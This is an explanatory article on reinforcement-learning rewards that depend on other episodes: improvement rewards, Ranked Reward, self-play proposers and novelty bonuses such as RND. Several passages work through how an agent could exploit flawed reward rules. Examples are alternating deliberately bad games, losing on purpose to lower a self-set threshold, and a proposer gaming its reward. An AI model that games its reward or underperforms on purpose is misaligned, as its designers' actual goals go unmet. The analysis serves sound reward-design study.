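# Rewards that depend on other episodes in reinforcement learning

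## What an episode is, and what breaks when rewards reach beyond it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step, the agent takes an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number as its reward. Training usually runs in episodes. An episode is one run of a task from a start state to an end, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze. The environment then resets and the next episode begins.

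In most reinforcement learning theory, an episode's score depends only on what happens in that episode. A win at chess, for example, is worth the same whether the agent won or lost the game before. But a designer may want an agent to beat its own earlier results, reach places that no earlier run reached, solve a problem at least once in several attempts, or leave descendants that do well. These goals are cross-episode objectives, because the value of one episode depends on what happens in others. Ordinary algorithms cannot optimise these objectives directly, so researchers have had to reformulate them.

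### The standard model

That model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function r(s, a) that gives the reward for taking action a in state s. The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Process (MDP)* illustrates it with a robot on a grid. The states are the squares, and the actions are moves such as "go forward", which may occasionally fail and leave the robot where it was. The designer writes the reward function to reflect the goal, which here is to reach a green house and avoid the traps.

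The process is Markov because the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction. In the course slides *CMPUT 365 Introduction to RL*, Machado suggests reading this as a restriction on the state, not on the process. The state must include everything useful from the past, though it need not contain everything that would be useful to know.

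Suppose the grid robot's actions are now accelerations of its wheels. Its location is no longer enough to predict where it will be next, because that also depends on its velocity, which can be worked out only by comparing the current location with the previous one. The process therefore looks non-Markovian. But if the designer includes both location and velocity in the state, the Markov property holds again. Adding the facts about the past that matter to the state is called state augmentation.

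The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state and is often a neural network. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards. Often the sum is discounted, which means that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps late counts as 8.1. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. It is recursive, since the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This recursion depends on the Markov property because it assumes that a state has the same value however the agent reached it.

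Many methods adjust the policy directly, either without the recursion or with it only as an aid. A policy gradient method lets the agent play an episode, then makes each action it took more probable in proportion to the return that followed. The policy's parameters θ change by α · G · ∇ ln π(a|s), where α is a step size, G is the return, π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to the action, and ∇ ln π(a|s) is the gradient, the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest. Single updates are noisy, but on average they point towards a higher expected return. To reduce the noise, practitioners subtract a number called the baseline from G. Whether comparing an episode with others does harm depends largely on whether the comparison serves only as a baseline.

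Two further assumptions usually go unstated. The first is that the reward rule stays the same throughout training. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, call an MDP stationary if the probabilities of next states and rewards do not change over time. The second is that the reset does not depend on the previous episode. Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, describes training as an infinite loop of finite episodes, which are alike because each begins with the same transition probabilities, regardless of how the last one ended or what the agent did in its final step. Although the loop never ends, the discount factor is 1 inside an episode and 0 at its terminal state, so nothing after the reset enters the return.

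### Rewards with a memory

Even within one episode, rewards often depend on earlier events. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and current deliveries, two deliveries can look the same but earn different rewards. A learner that treats these rewards as Markovian may settle on never making coffee or always making it, regardless of requests, depending on how often people ask and how much a cup costs to make.

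State augmentation fixes this too. The robot needs one extra variable, which records whether an order is outstanding, and Gaon and Brafman say that some such addition always exists except in pathological cases. They study a harder case, in which the agent isn't told which facts about the past matter. The agent records its runs and which of them led to a reward. An automaton-learning algorithm then builds a finite-state machine, a device with a limited number of internal states, meant to distinguish the rewarded histories from the others. The machine's current state becomes part of the agent's state. Gaon and Brafman tried two automaton learners and proved that with one of them, L*, the method converges to an optimal policy in the limit. The proof requires that a finite-state machine can recognise the rewarded histories and that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. It also covers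 only methods that store a separate entry for each state. Deep networks raise the separate problem of choosing what to add to the state and how to represent it.

Rewards of this kind are common. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that most of the literature assumes a reward that depends on the current state and action or on the latest transition, but adds that this is not enough in general. Its example is an agent in the video game Minecraft told to shear a sheep for wool. A single state seldom shows whether the agent has done so, so the makers of the MineDojo system trained a reward model that compares the last several frames with the instruction.

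*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the most general version, in which the reward at step t can depend on every observation and action since the start of the episode. The history restarts at each reset, and the objective is still the expected sum of rewards within one episode. A cross-episode objective needs a history that extends past resets, or a different kind of sum.

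### Three directions

A reward can depend on other episodes in three ways. It can depend on earlier episodes, as when an agent earns a point for beating its last result or for entering a room it has never entered before. It can depend on other episodes in the same batch, which is the set of runs a policy produces between updates. For example, if the goal is at least one correct proof in eight attempts, a correct attempt changes the outcome only if the other seven fail. A reward can also depend on later episodes, as when a run counts as good only if the runs that descend from it go well.

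When a reward becomes known depends on which other episodes it uses. A comparison with earlier episodes is available as soon as the current episode ends. A score for a batch is available only when the whole batch is finished, and someone then has to decide how to divide it among the episodes. A reward that depends on later episodes may not arrive until the policy has changed many times, so the learner has to record which old behaviour the reward belongs to.

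### An agent that earns reward for improving

A small example shows what goes wrong. An agent plays the same short game repeatedly and can score either 0 or 10 in each episode. The designer wants the agent to improve, so the reward at the end of each episode is max(0, x − y), where x is the score in that episode and y is the score in the previous one, with y = 0 for the first episode. An agent that scores 10, 10, 0, 10 earns rewards of 10, 0, 0, 10.

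In the first two episodes, the agent may have passed through exactly the same states and taken the same actions, yet it earned 10 in one and nothing in the other. No function r(s, a) can return both numbers. A learner that sees only the current game will estimate some average of the two, weighted by how often a low score came before.

That average also changes as the agent improves. Suppose the agent scores 10 with probability p, independently in each episode, and a high score is rewarded only if the previous episode's score was low. A high score then earns 10 × (1 − p) points on average, which falls from 9 to 1 as p rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The designer's formula stays the same, but the agent's improvement reduces the average reward for the same observations and actions.

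Standard methods can fail when an environment drifts. Chen and Allen built a gridworld whose dynamics change over time and tested Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. It failed to find the best policy, while versions that kept separate estimates for separate times succeeded. A related remedy, which they credit to earlier work on fixed-length tasks, is to include the time step in the state. That would not be enough for the improving agent, because its reward depends on its own record, and two training runs of equal length can have quite different records.

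The episodes are also no longer independent samples. A policy gradient method averages over a batch and assumes that each episode is drawn independently from the same distribution. Here, two episodes in a row can never both earn 10, because a high score in one rules out a reward in the next. The total reward even depends on the order of the scores. Scores of 0, 10, 0, 10 earn 20 in total, while the same scores in the order 0, 0, 10, 10 earn only 10.

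Each score also affects the next episode, because it sets the mark that episode has to beat. The return stops at the reset between episodes, so the learner assigns no credit or blame for this effect. In the present game that is fortunate. Within any single episode, a high score earns at least as much as a low one (10 against 0 after a bad game, 0 against 0 after a good one), so a learner that counts only the current episode will drift towards high scores, though more and more slowly as they are rewarded less often. If an action's benefits came entirely in later episodes, the same cut-off would leave the learner with nothing to learn from.

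### Putting the last score into the state

In the coffee robot example, the obvious repair is to add the last score to the state. The agent then starts each episode in one of two situations, and the reward is again a fixed function of the situation and what the agent does. The last column gives the plain difference x − y for later comparison.

| Last score (y) | Score now (x) | Reward max(0, x − y) | Difference x − y |
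|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The Markov property holds again, and the drift is gone, since the average fell only because these rows were mixed in changing proportions. But the episodes are no longer alike in Huang's sense. How one episode ends now determines the state in which the next begins, so a learner maximizing the designer's total should account for that effect. We can do this by giving actions credit for rewards in later episodes. Each episode becomes one step in a single long problem, much as researchers in meta-reinforcement learning join several episodes into one, with a discount factor of 0.9 per episode.

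Write V(0) for the value of starting an episode when the last score was 0, and V(10) for its value when the last score was 10. Under the best plan:

- V(0) is the larger of 10 + 0.9 × V(10), from scoring high, and 0.9 × V(0), from scoring low.
- V(10) is the larger of 0.9 × V(10), from scoring high again, and 0.9 × V(0), from scoring low.

After a good game, neither choice earns an immediate reward, so only the state in which the next game starts matters. A last score of 0 is the better state because the agent can earn a reward only from there. The best move after a good game is therefore to play a bad one, and V(10) = 0.9 × V(0). Substituting this into the first line gives V(0) = 10 + 0.81 × V(0), so V(0) = 10/(1 − 0.81), or about 52.6, and V(10) is about 47.4. Checking the alternatives confirms the solution, since scoring low after a bad game would give 47.4 instead of 52.6, and scoring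 high after a good game would give 42.6 instead of 47.4.

The optimal agent therefore alternates good and bad episodes forever. An agent that always plays well earns 10 in its first episode and nothing afterwards. Alternating is better for any discount factor γ above zero, not just 0.9, because it is worth 10/(1 − γ²), which is more than 10. The incentive to alternate disappears only when γ is zero, so that credit stops at the reset even though the state includes the last score. Even then, the agent has no reason to prefer a good game to a bad one after a success.

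The incentive to let the score fall and then raise it again comes from the reward rule, not from state augmentation. The rule rewards every rise in score and doesn't penalize falls, so the incentive was there from the start, but a learner without access to the last score or the next episode couldn't exploit it. Augmenting the state makes the problem a proper MDP. The agent can then solve it as written, which exposes any flaws in the reward design.

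### Charging for the falls

Suppose the designer drops the max and sets the reward to x − y, even when that is negative. Alternating between good and bad games now gives rewards of 10, −10, 10, −10 and so on, with a discounted total of 10 − 9 + 8.1 − …, or 10/1.9, about 5.3. Always playing well still gives a total of 10. A single bad game also lowers the total, because it reduces the reward by 10 immediately and the recovery one episode later adds only 9 after discounting.

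This works for every sequence of scores. In the discounted sum of the differences, each score is added in its own episode and subtracted in the next, where it has 0.9 times the weight. The total is therefore a tenth of the discounted sum of the scores, minus the starting mark, which is 0 here. Always playing well gives a discounted sum of 100, and a tenth of that is 10. Alternation gives 52.6, and a tenth of that is 5.3. The signed difference therefore ranks all plans exactly as the plain score does. It is safe, but in the long-run problem using it is equivalent to rewarding the plain score.

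*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a general theorem that covers this case. The paper is about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner, and it traces some well-known shaping "bugs" to extra rewards of the wrong form. In the right form, the designer attaches a number, called a potential, to each state, and the extra reward is γ times the new state's potential minus the old state's potential. Adding this reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Without more knowledge of the problem, no other change is guaranteed to do so, apart from a simple rescaling of the reward. If the potential is the last score and γ is 0.9, the reward x − y splits into 0.9x − y, which has the right form, and 0.1x, which is an ordinary reward for scoring.

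Without discounting, potential differences add up to zero around any closed loop. The clipped reward max(0, x − y) lacks this property because it counts increases in score but ignores decreases, so an agent receives 10 each time its score rises by 10 and falls back.

### When comparison is harmless

Some comparisons with other episodes don't need this care. If an ordinary learner's returns stop at the reset and its return is the plain score x, a policy gradient method may subtract a baseline b from x, which makes the update proportional to (x − b) · ∇ ln π(a|s). The baseline contributes nothing on average, because its expected contribution is b times the sum, over all actions, of π(a|s) · ∇ ln π(a|s). Each term equals ∇π(a|s), and since the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, their gradients add up to 0. According to the course notes *Policy Gradient Methods*, the baseline may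 be any function, even a random variable, as long as it does not vary with the action.

The score of the previous episode meets that condition, because it is already on the books when the current episode begins. Let the agent score high with probability one half, and let a single parameter, the log-odds of a high score, control that probability. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 for a high score and −0.5 for a low one. The updates, leaving out the step size, come out as follows:

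- With no baseline, a high score gives an update of 5 and a low score gives 0, which makes 2.5 on average.
- With a last score of 10 as the baseline, a high score gives 0. A low score gives −10 × −0.5, or 5. The average is again 2.5.
- With the average score of 5 as the baseline, both outcomes give exactly 2.5, and the noise is gone.
- With the clipped reward and a last score of 10, both outcomes give 0, and the agent learns nothing.

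Clipping fails the test because the amount it subtracts depends on what the agent did. After a good game, max(0, x − y) takes 10 away from a high score and nothing from a low one.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons within a batch. If the runs are independent, the average score of the other runs is a valid baseline for each run. Many implementations instead average the whole batch, including the run's own score, so the baseline depends on the run's actions. This does little harm, because with n runs it multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/n without changing its direction.

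This protection lasts only while returns stop at the reset. Once returns include rewards from later episodes, subtracting the last score penalises the earlier actions that produced it. That penalty makes a deliberately bad game attractive whenever the bad game is not itself penalised.

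## Scoring an agent against its own recent games: Ranked Reward

A reward can also depend on how a game's score compares with hundreds of earlier ones. In *Ranked Reward*, Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) wanted to bring self-play to single-player problems. They counted a game as a win if its score beat most of the agent's recent scores and as a loss if it fell short.

In self-play, a program learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did to master chess, shogi and Go. It needs no human games, and its opponent is always about as strong as it is. If the opponent were much weaker or much stronger, the program would win or lose whatever moves it made, so the results wouldn't show which moves were better. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) provides modest evidence that a matched opponent helps. An agent that learned the card game against its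 current self won 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points more often than one that faced older versions of itself.

In a single-player task such as packing a box, the agent gets a score but has no opponent to raise the standard as it improves. Ranked Reward uses the agent's own scores from recent games as the standard.

### How the algorithm works

Laterre and colleagues tested the method on a version of bin packing. The agent places rectangular items one at a time, choosing each item, its position and its rotation. Its goal is to fit them all in the smallest possible box. The score is C*/C, where C is the surface area of the final box and C* is the surface area of a cube with the same volume as the items. In two dimensions, width plus height replaces surface area. A perfect packing scores 1, and the agent receives no reward until it has placed the last item.

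Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays 50 new packing problems. Before each placement it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible continuations, here with 300 simulations. A neural network guides the search by estimating which placements are promising and how the game will end. The search returns improved probabilities for the next placement, and the agent draws its move from them.
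2. When a game ends, the agent adds the score to a buffer of the latest 250 scores. It then computes a threshold, which is the score at a chosen percentile of the buffer. At the 75th percentile, about a quarter of recent scores lie above it.
3. The game earns a reward z of +1 if its score is above the threshold and −1 if it is below. A coin flip settles ties, except that a perfect score of 1 always wins.
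4. The agent stores every position from the game together with the search's probabilities and z. The network then trains on random samples from the latest 500 games and learns to predict both.

The win-or-loss reward also guides the search. When a simulated continuation reaches a finished packing, the search counts it as a win or a loss instead of using its raw score.

Deciding ties by coin flip is meant to keep the agent improving. If ties counted as wins, an agent that always scored 0.8 would have a threshold of 0.8 and win every game. With the coin flip, its reward averages 0, and it can raise that to +1 by scoring higher.

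### Results on bin packing

Laterre and colleagues made their problems by cutting up a square or a cube, so a perfect packing always existed. They first trained on ten-item problems, using either the raw score or a ranked reward with its threshold at the 50th, 75th or 90th percentile. All three ranked versions learned faster than the raw-score version, and the 75th percentile did best. In two dimensions, the best imperfect packing scored 0.96, which is hard to tell from a perfect 1, but ranking can turn that small gap into the difference between −1 and +1. They suggest that the 50th percentile rewarded too many imperfect packings, while the 90th gave the agent too few wins to learn from early on.

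They then tested the 75th-percentile version on problems with 10, 20, 30 and 50 items. They compared it with a tree search without a network, a heuristic that picks the item wasting the least space, a network trained on known solutions, and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. They report a lead of more than 6% over Gurobi, the best of these, rising to 15% on larger problems. Much of that lead reflects Gurobi's five-minute time limit. Gurobi found optimal packings for ten items, so no method could beat it there, but on larger problems it sometimes barely found a valid packing.

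The trained networks playing without search give a cleaner test of the reward rule. Their mean scores were:

| Reward used in training | 2D, 10 items | 2D, 50 items | 3D, 10 items | 3D, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| 50th percentile | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| 75th percentile | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.816 |
| 90th percentile | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.871 | 0.817 |

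Ranking helped a great deal on three-dimensional problems but hardly at all on two-dimensional ones. The 75th-percentile threshold had looked best in training, but agents trained with it scored lower than agents trained on the raw reward on two-dimensional problems of every size. The 50th percentile was the best choice overall.

### Morpion Solitaire and the problem of ties

*Tackling Morpion Solitaire with AlphaZero-like Ranked Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Preuss and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to a pencil-and-paper game. The player starts with 36 circles on a grid. On each move, the player adds a circle to complete a row of five, then draws a line through the row. The aim is to make as many moves as possible. In the paper's version, two lines in the same direction may not share a circle.

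The agent's best game lasted 67 moves. The human record was 68, and a search program had reached 82 in 2010. Tree search was too slow for routine play on such a large board, so the agent usually took its moves directly from the network. Wang (2021) adds in his thesis, *Searching by learning*, that the agent played a search-assisted game only once every ten rounds. The result shows that rankings can train a player close to the human record, but not how much they helped, because the authors report no run with the raw score for comparison.

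They also warn that a small buffer can fill with scores near 67, and training then gets stuck. In *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Quantum-inspired Algorithm for Combinatorial Optimization*, Beloborodov, Ulanov and colleagues (2020) traced a similar failure to the coin flip. Their agent tuned an algorithm that splits a network's nodes into two groups to maximise the total weight of the links between them. On one network, many splits scored 11,617, while the best known scored 11,620. Once 11,617 filled the buffer, it became the threshold, and most games tied it and earned a random +1 or −1. A rare better split also earned +1, so it was hard to distinguish from the many random wins.

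They replace the coin flip with a fixed reward for ties, chosen so that recent rewards average zero. The reward for a score falls as the agent repeats it more often, while the reward for beating it stays the same. They also scale wins and losses to balance them. On ten test networks, the new rule raised the share solved from 0.53 to 0.73 for agents trained from scratch, and from 0.70 to 0.80 for agents with earlier training on random networks.

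### A threshold changes the goal

Subtracting a baseline from every score doesn't change how strategies rank, but applying a threshold can reverse the ranking. Suppose strategy A always scores 0.7, while strategy B scores 0.9 in 40% of games and 0.3 in the rest. B averages 0.54, which is lower than A's 0.7.

With rewards of +1 and −1, the average reward is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. At a threshold of 0.75, A always loses and averages −1, while B wins 40% of the time and averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. At a threshold of 0.6, A always wins and averages 1, while B still averages −0.2. The agent therefore maximises its chance of beating the threshold, and the margin doesn't affect its reward.

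In Ranked Reward, the agent's own recent scores set the threshold, so the strategy it prefers can depend on which one it has been playing. Suppose the threshold is the 75th percentile of those scores and all problems are equally difficult. An agent that has been playing A has a threshold of 0.7. All its games tie, for an average reward of 0, and switching to B would average −0.2, so it stays with A. An agent that has been playing B has a threshold of 0.9, because 40% of its recent scores are that high. B now averages −0.6, since its best games only tie, but A would lose every game. This agent stays with B, even though B has the lower mean score. If the threshold were the 50th percentile, it would drop to 0.3 for this agent, A would win every game, and the agent would switch to A.

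### One threshold for easy and hard problems

A single threshold also ignores differences in difficulty, so an agent can lose after playing well on a hard problem or win after playing badly on an easy one. Laterre and colleagues tried playing each problem several times to make the comparison fairer, but saw no improvement because their problems were of similar difficulty. Their exception for perfect scores also protected the best packings. That exception is impossible when the best possible score is unknown, so the agent may find an optimal solution and still receive −1.

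In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to choose how finely to compress each frame of a video without exceeding a target bitrate. They kept a separate moving average of past results for each pairing of video and target bitrate. The agent won by improving on that average, with the bitrate limit taking priority over picture quality. Its files were 6.28% smaller on average than the standard controller's at the same quality. That figure measures the whole system, not the reward rule alone, though they also tried a conventional penalty for exceeding the limit and couldn't get reasonable results.

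Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems*, argue that a single number also gives the agent too little information about how to improve. Their agent plans against the moves of an earlier version of itself on the same problem, comparing positions along the way. On route-planning problems with 100 cities, the best variant of this agent produced tours 3.16% longer than optimal. Tours were 44.43% longer than optimal for an agent that had to beat only the earlier version's final score, and 17.72% longer for the best agent with no such comparison. These results show that a self-set target can do worse than the plain score, though the main results come from one random seed and the final-score rule was not Ranked Reward's percentile rule.

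### Labels that go out of date

The threshold normally rises as the agent improves, but the stored rewards don't change. A packing that scores 0.80 wins when the threshold is 0.75 but loses once it reaches 0.85. Both labels can end up in the same training set, and the network can't account for the difference because its input includes the items but not the threshold. This is the same drift as in the 0-or-10 example. Keeping only the latest 500 games limits it, since at 50 games a round each label is dropped after ten rounds.

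In the two-player system of *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020), the reward is the fraction of recent games whose outcome the player has beaten. The system doesn't store this reward. Its network predicts the probabilities of a win, draw or loss and the number of moves left, and the program converts this prediction into a reward using the latest ranking. Old training data therefore stays correct when the ranking changes. In a small chess-like game, the agent started slowly because it had no earlier games to rank against, but then learned to play well.

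Using the same approach for one-player scores would take more than a predicted average, because a prediction of 0.54 for strategy B doesn't show its 40% chance of beating 0.75. Another option is state augmentation, which adds information to the state. Mandhane and colleagues point out that their moving averages could be added this way.

### Why the agent doesn't lower the bar

A bad game makes the next few thresholds slightly easier to beat but, as in the 0-or-10 example, training doesn't credit a game's moves for rewards earned in later games. The bad game itself earns only −1, so the agent has no reason to play badly on purpose.

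Joining the games into one long problem would change that. Suppose the agent can choose to score 0.8 or 0.3 in each game, with the threshold at the 75th percentile. If it always scores 0.8, it ties with itself and averages 0. If it scores 0.8 in just under a quarter of its games, the threshold falls to 0.3. Scores of 0.8 then count as wins and scores of 0.3 as ties, so the average reward is almost 0.25. Getting there from a buffer full of 0.8s takes about 190 losses in a row, so the plan is worthwhile only if the agent gives weight to rewards hundreds of games ahead, which it would not do with a discount factor of 0.9 per game.

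A record that never falls also keeps an agent from being rewarded twice for the same improvement. In *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (2026), an agent chooses a microscope's next measurement and earns a reward for any increase in the best response so far. A weaker response earns nothing and leaves the record unchanged, so the rewards over a whole campaign add up to the final record minus the first, divided by a constant. However, one lucky early measurement can leave many good later ones unrewarded.

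### The idea in 2025 and 2026

Several recent one-player systems in the AlphaZero tradition use fixed scores instead of ranks. *PolarZero* (2025), which designs components of error-correcting codes, trains on each episode's total reward. The tree-search method in *Fast stabilizer state preparation via AI-optimized graph decimation* (2026) learns to predict how many actions remain before a quantum-computing task is complete. *RadonBench* (2026) covers a geometry system whose rewards follow a fixed formula.

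*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) supplements the score with a bonus based on the agent's own record. A language model writes code for machine-learning competitions, and the system keeps up to 128 of its best solutions. A new solution that beats them all gets a bonus of 0.5.

In scientific discovery, the goal may be to beat a threshold. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) defines success as finding one result better than the best known, even if the average attempt is poor. *CURIO* (2026) uses a smoother objective from earlier work, the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is the score and a larger β puts more weight on high scores. This objective doesn't need a threshold, but it does require choosing β. For the two strategies above, A scores higher on it when β is small, and B overtakes A when β reaches about 3.9.

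Other researchers keep the difficulty suited to the agent by changing the problems. In *CompassPlay* (2026), one model proposes coding or mathematics tasks and another tries to solve them. The paper sets out to improve on a common reward for the proposer: the solver's failure rate, provided that the solver succeeds at least once. This common reward brings back an opponent, because the proposer earns more when the solver fails more often. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable proposer can find strategies that maximise its own reward while the solver learns nothing useful.

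## Rewarding novelty: exploration bonuses that count earlier episodes

Whereas Ranked Reward compares a game's score with earlier scores, a novelty reward depends on how often the agent has visited a place before, and is highest for places it has rarely been. Researchers use novelty rewards mainly for tasks that give almost no feedback until the agent has done many things right.

In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) test agents on one such task, called DeepSea. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns. At each step it moves down one row and chooses left or right. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right corner but a small penalty for every move to the right, so its early experience favours going left. An agent that moves at random reaches the goal about once in 2^N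 episodes, which is once in a thousand for N = 10 and once in a billion for N = 30.

### The count bonus

An exploration bonus gives the agent something to learn from before it finds the goal. The training reward becomes r + β · b, where r is the reward from the environment, b measures novelty and β sets the bonus's weight. The classic choice for b is 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, including the current visit. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the ninth 0.33. A simpler version gives 1 for the first visit and nothing afterwards.

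The bonus uses a square root because the error in an average of n noisy measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bonus therefore roughly tracks how much the agent still has to learn about a state. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) describes an older rule for choosing among slot machines that uses the same idea. The player picks the machine with the highest sum of its average payout so far and √(2 log t / n), where t is the total number of plays so far and n is the number of plays on that machine. The player's total loss, compared with always playing the best machine, then grows only logarithmically with t.

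### Old bonuses in the learned value

The slot-machine player recalculates the bonus before every choice, but a reinforcement learner usually adds the bonus to the reward and learns a value from the sum. In *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, Morere and Ramos (2020) identify this as a problem because old bonuses remain in the learned value after the current bonus has fallen.

Suppose the agent's estimate for a room is the average of all the bonuses it has received there:

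| Visits | Current bonus | Average bonus so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The estimate is always too high after the first visit, and with more visits it approaches twice the current bonus. The error also spreads, because the value of a corridor depends on the value of the room it leads to, and the agent corrects the corridor's value only when it trains on the corridor again. A room the agent has never entered would earn a bonus of 1, but if estimates start at zero, the agent will prefer the room it has already seen nine times. Morere and Ramos say agents tend to explore too much for this reason and can get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring states.

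As in the 0-or-10 game, the agent's own behaviour changes its reward over time. Counts carry over from one episode to the next, so an agent that repeats an episode move for move earns less the second time. Here the designer wants the reward to fall, because this sends the agent somewhere new. The difficulty is that the agent can't see how far the reward has fallen.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a bonus lasting too long can also keep the agent exploring what it already understands and pull the final policy away from the best one. The count bonus fades slowly and is still 0.01 after 10,000 visits. It also lacks the potential-difference form that would guarantee an unchanged optimal policy while the bonus lasts.

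### Random network distillation

Counting works in a small maze. In a video game, where the state is an image, the agent may never see exactly the same state twice, so nearly every count is 1. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replace the count with a prediction error. Their method, known as RND, uses two neural networks:

1. The target network has random weights that never change. It turns each observation into a list of numbers.
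2. The predictor network trains on the observations the agent collects and learns to reproduce the target's output.
3. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs.

The predictor is accurate on observations similar to those it has trained on and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The predictor's error on new images of that digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of it.

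Earlier methods rewarded the agent for errors in predicting its next observation, which draws the agent to anything unpredictable. The standard illustration is a television showing static, which no amount of experience makes predictable. Something similar happened when Burda and colleagues trained an agent with this kind of reward to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game with rewards hundreds of steps apart. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the agent couldn't tell whether one more step would take it through a doorway, and it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Predicting a random target avoids this problem because the target's output is a fixed function of the current observation.

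Other rewards can also favor novelty that provides no useful information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) examines a reward for spreading visits evenly over states. In its three-state example, every optimal policy moves to a state that is random but uninformative and stays there.

With RND, the agent averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus, 400 with the next-observation bonus and 4,753 for an average human. The agent also scored much higher with RND than without a bonus on *Venture* and *Private Eye*, but RND made little difference on *Solaris*, and the agent found no positive reward on *Pitfall!*.

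RND's bonus also drifts, at a speed that depends on how fast the predictor learns. When Burda and colleagues ran more copies of the game in parallel, they trained the predictor on only part of the extra data so that the bonus would not disappear sooner. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the decline more regular by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution instead of fixing it. This makes it possible to calculate how the bonus converges, assuming that the distributions for different states are independent. The paper acknowledges that similar states may violate this assumption.

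### Counting over all of training or within one episode

A global bonus keeps its count over the whole of training, while an episodic bonus restarts the count at zero in every episode. Only the global bonus makes one episode's reward depend on other episodes. An episodic bonus, like the coffee robot's reward, depends on what happened earlier in the same episode.

*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) gives an example in which only the global bonus works. An agent starts at the entrance to several corridors, one of which has a reward at the end, and it has time to walk down only one corridor per episode. Under an episodic bonus, every corridor counts as new in each episode, so the agent can earn the maximum bonus by walking to the end of the same corridor every time. If there are ten corridors, it has a one in ten chance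 of settling on the one with the reward. Under a global bonus, each square of a corridor earns a bonus of only 0.5 by the fourth trip, while each square of an untried corridor still earns 1. The agent therefore tries other corridors and eventually finds the reward.

The converse case is MultiRoom, a game in which the agent crosses six rooms to reach a goal and dies if it touches the lava walls. Each episode can have a new map. If the bonus depends on how often the agent has visited each map coordinate, a global count includes visits from earlier maps, so the agent may have already used up the bonus at the goal's new position. An episodic bonus avoids this because its counts reset when the map changes.

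Henaff and colleagues tested both bonuses in MiniHack, a family of small dungeon games. The global bonus was 1/√N, and the episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit in an episode and 0 afterwards. They also tested the product of the two. In some tests the bonus counted the game's text messages, such as "The door opens!", instead of positions. The table gives the average reward over five training runs. Without any bonus, the average reward was close to zero everywhere.

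| Task | Number of maps | Bonus counts | Global | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 1 | positions | 0.99 | 0.83 | |
| MultiRoom | 3 | positions | 0.59 | 0.92 | |
| MultiRoom | 5 | positions | 0.23 | 0.98 | |
| MultiRoom | 10 | positions | 0.02 | 0.78 | |
| MultiRoom | unlimited | positions | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Corridors | 1 | positions | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| KeyRoom | unlimited | messages | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
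| MultiRoom | unlimited | messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

The global bonus goes from near-perfect to useless as the number of maps rises from one to ten. But the last row shows that it can still work when the maps change. A message about an opening door signals progress on every map, so what the agent learned from earlier maps remains useful. Henaff and colleagues conclude that the global bonus works when the same features, whether positions or messages, are valuable in every episode, and fails when their value changes a lot between episodes. The episodic bonus rewards the agent for covering everything within a single episode, which it may not have time to do. Its results also varied widely between runs in Corridors and in MultiRoom with messages.

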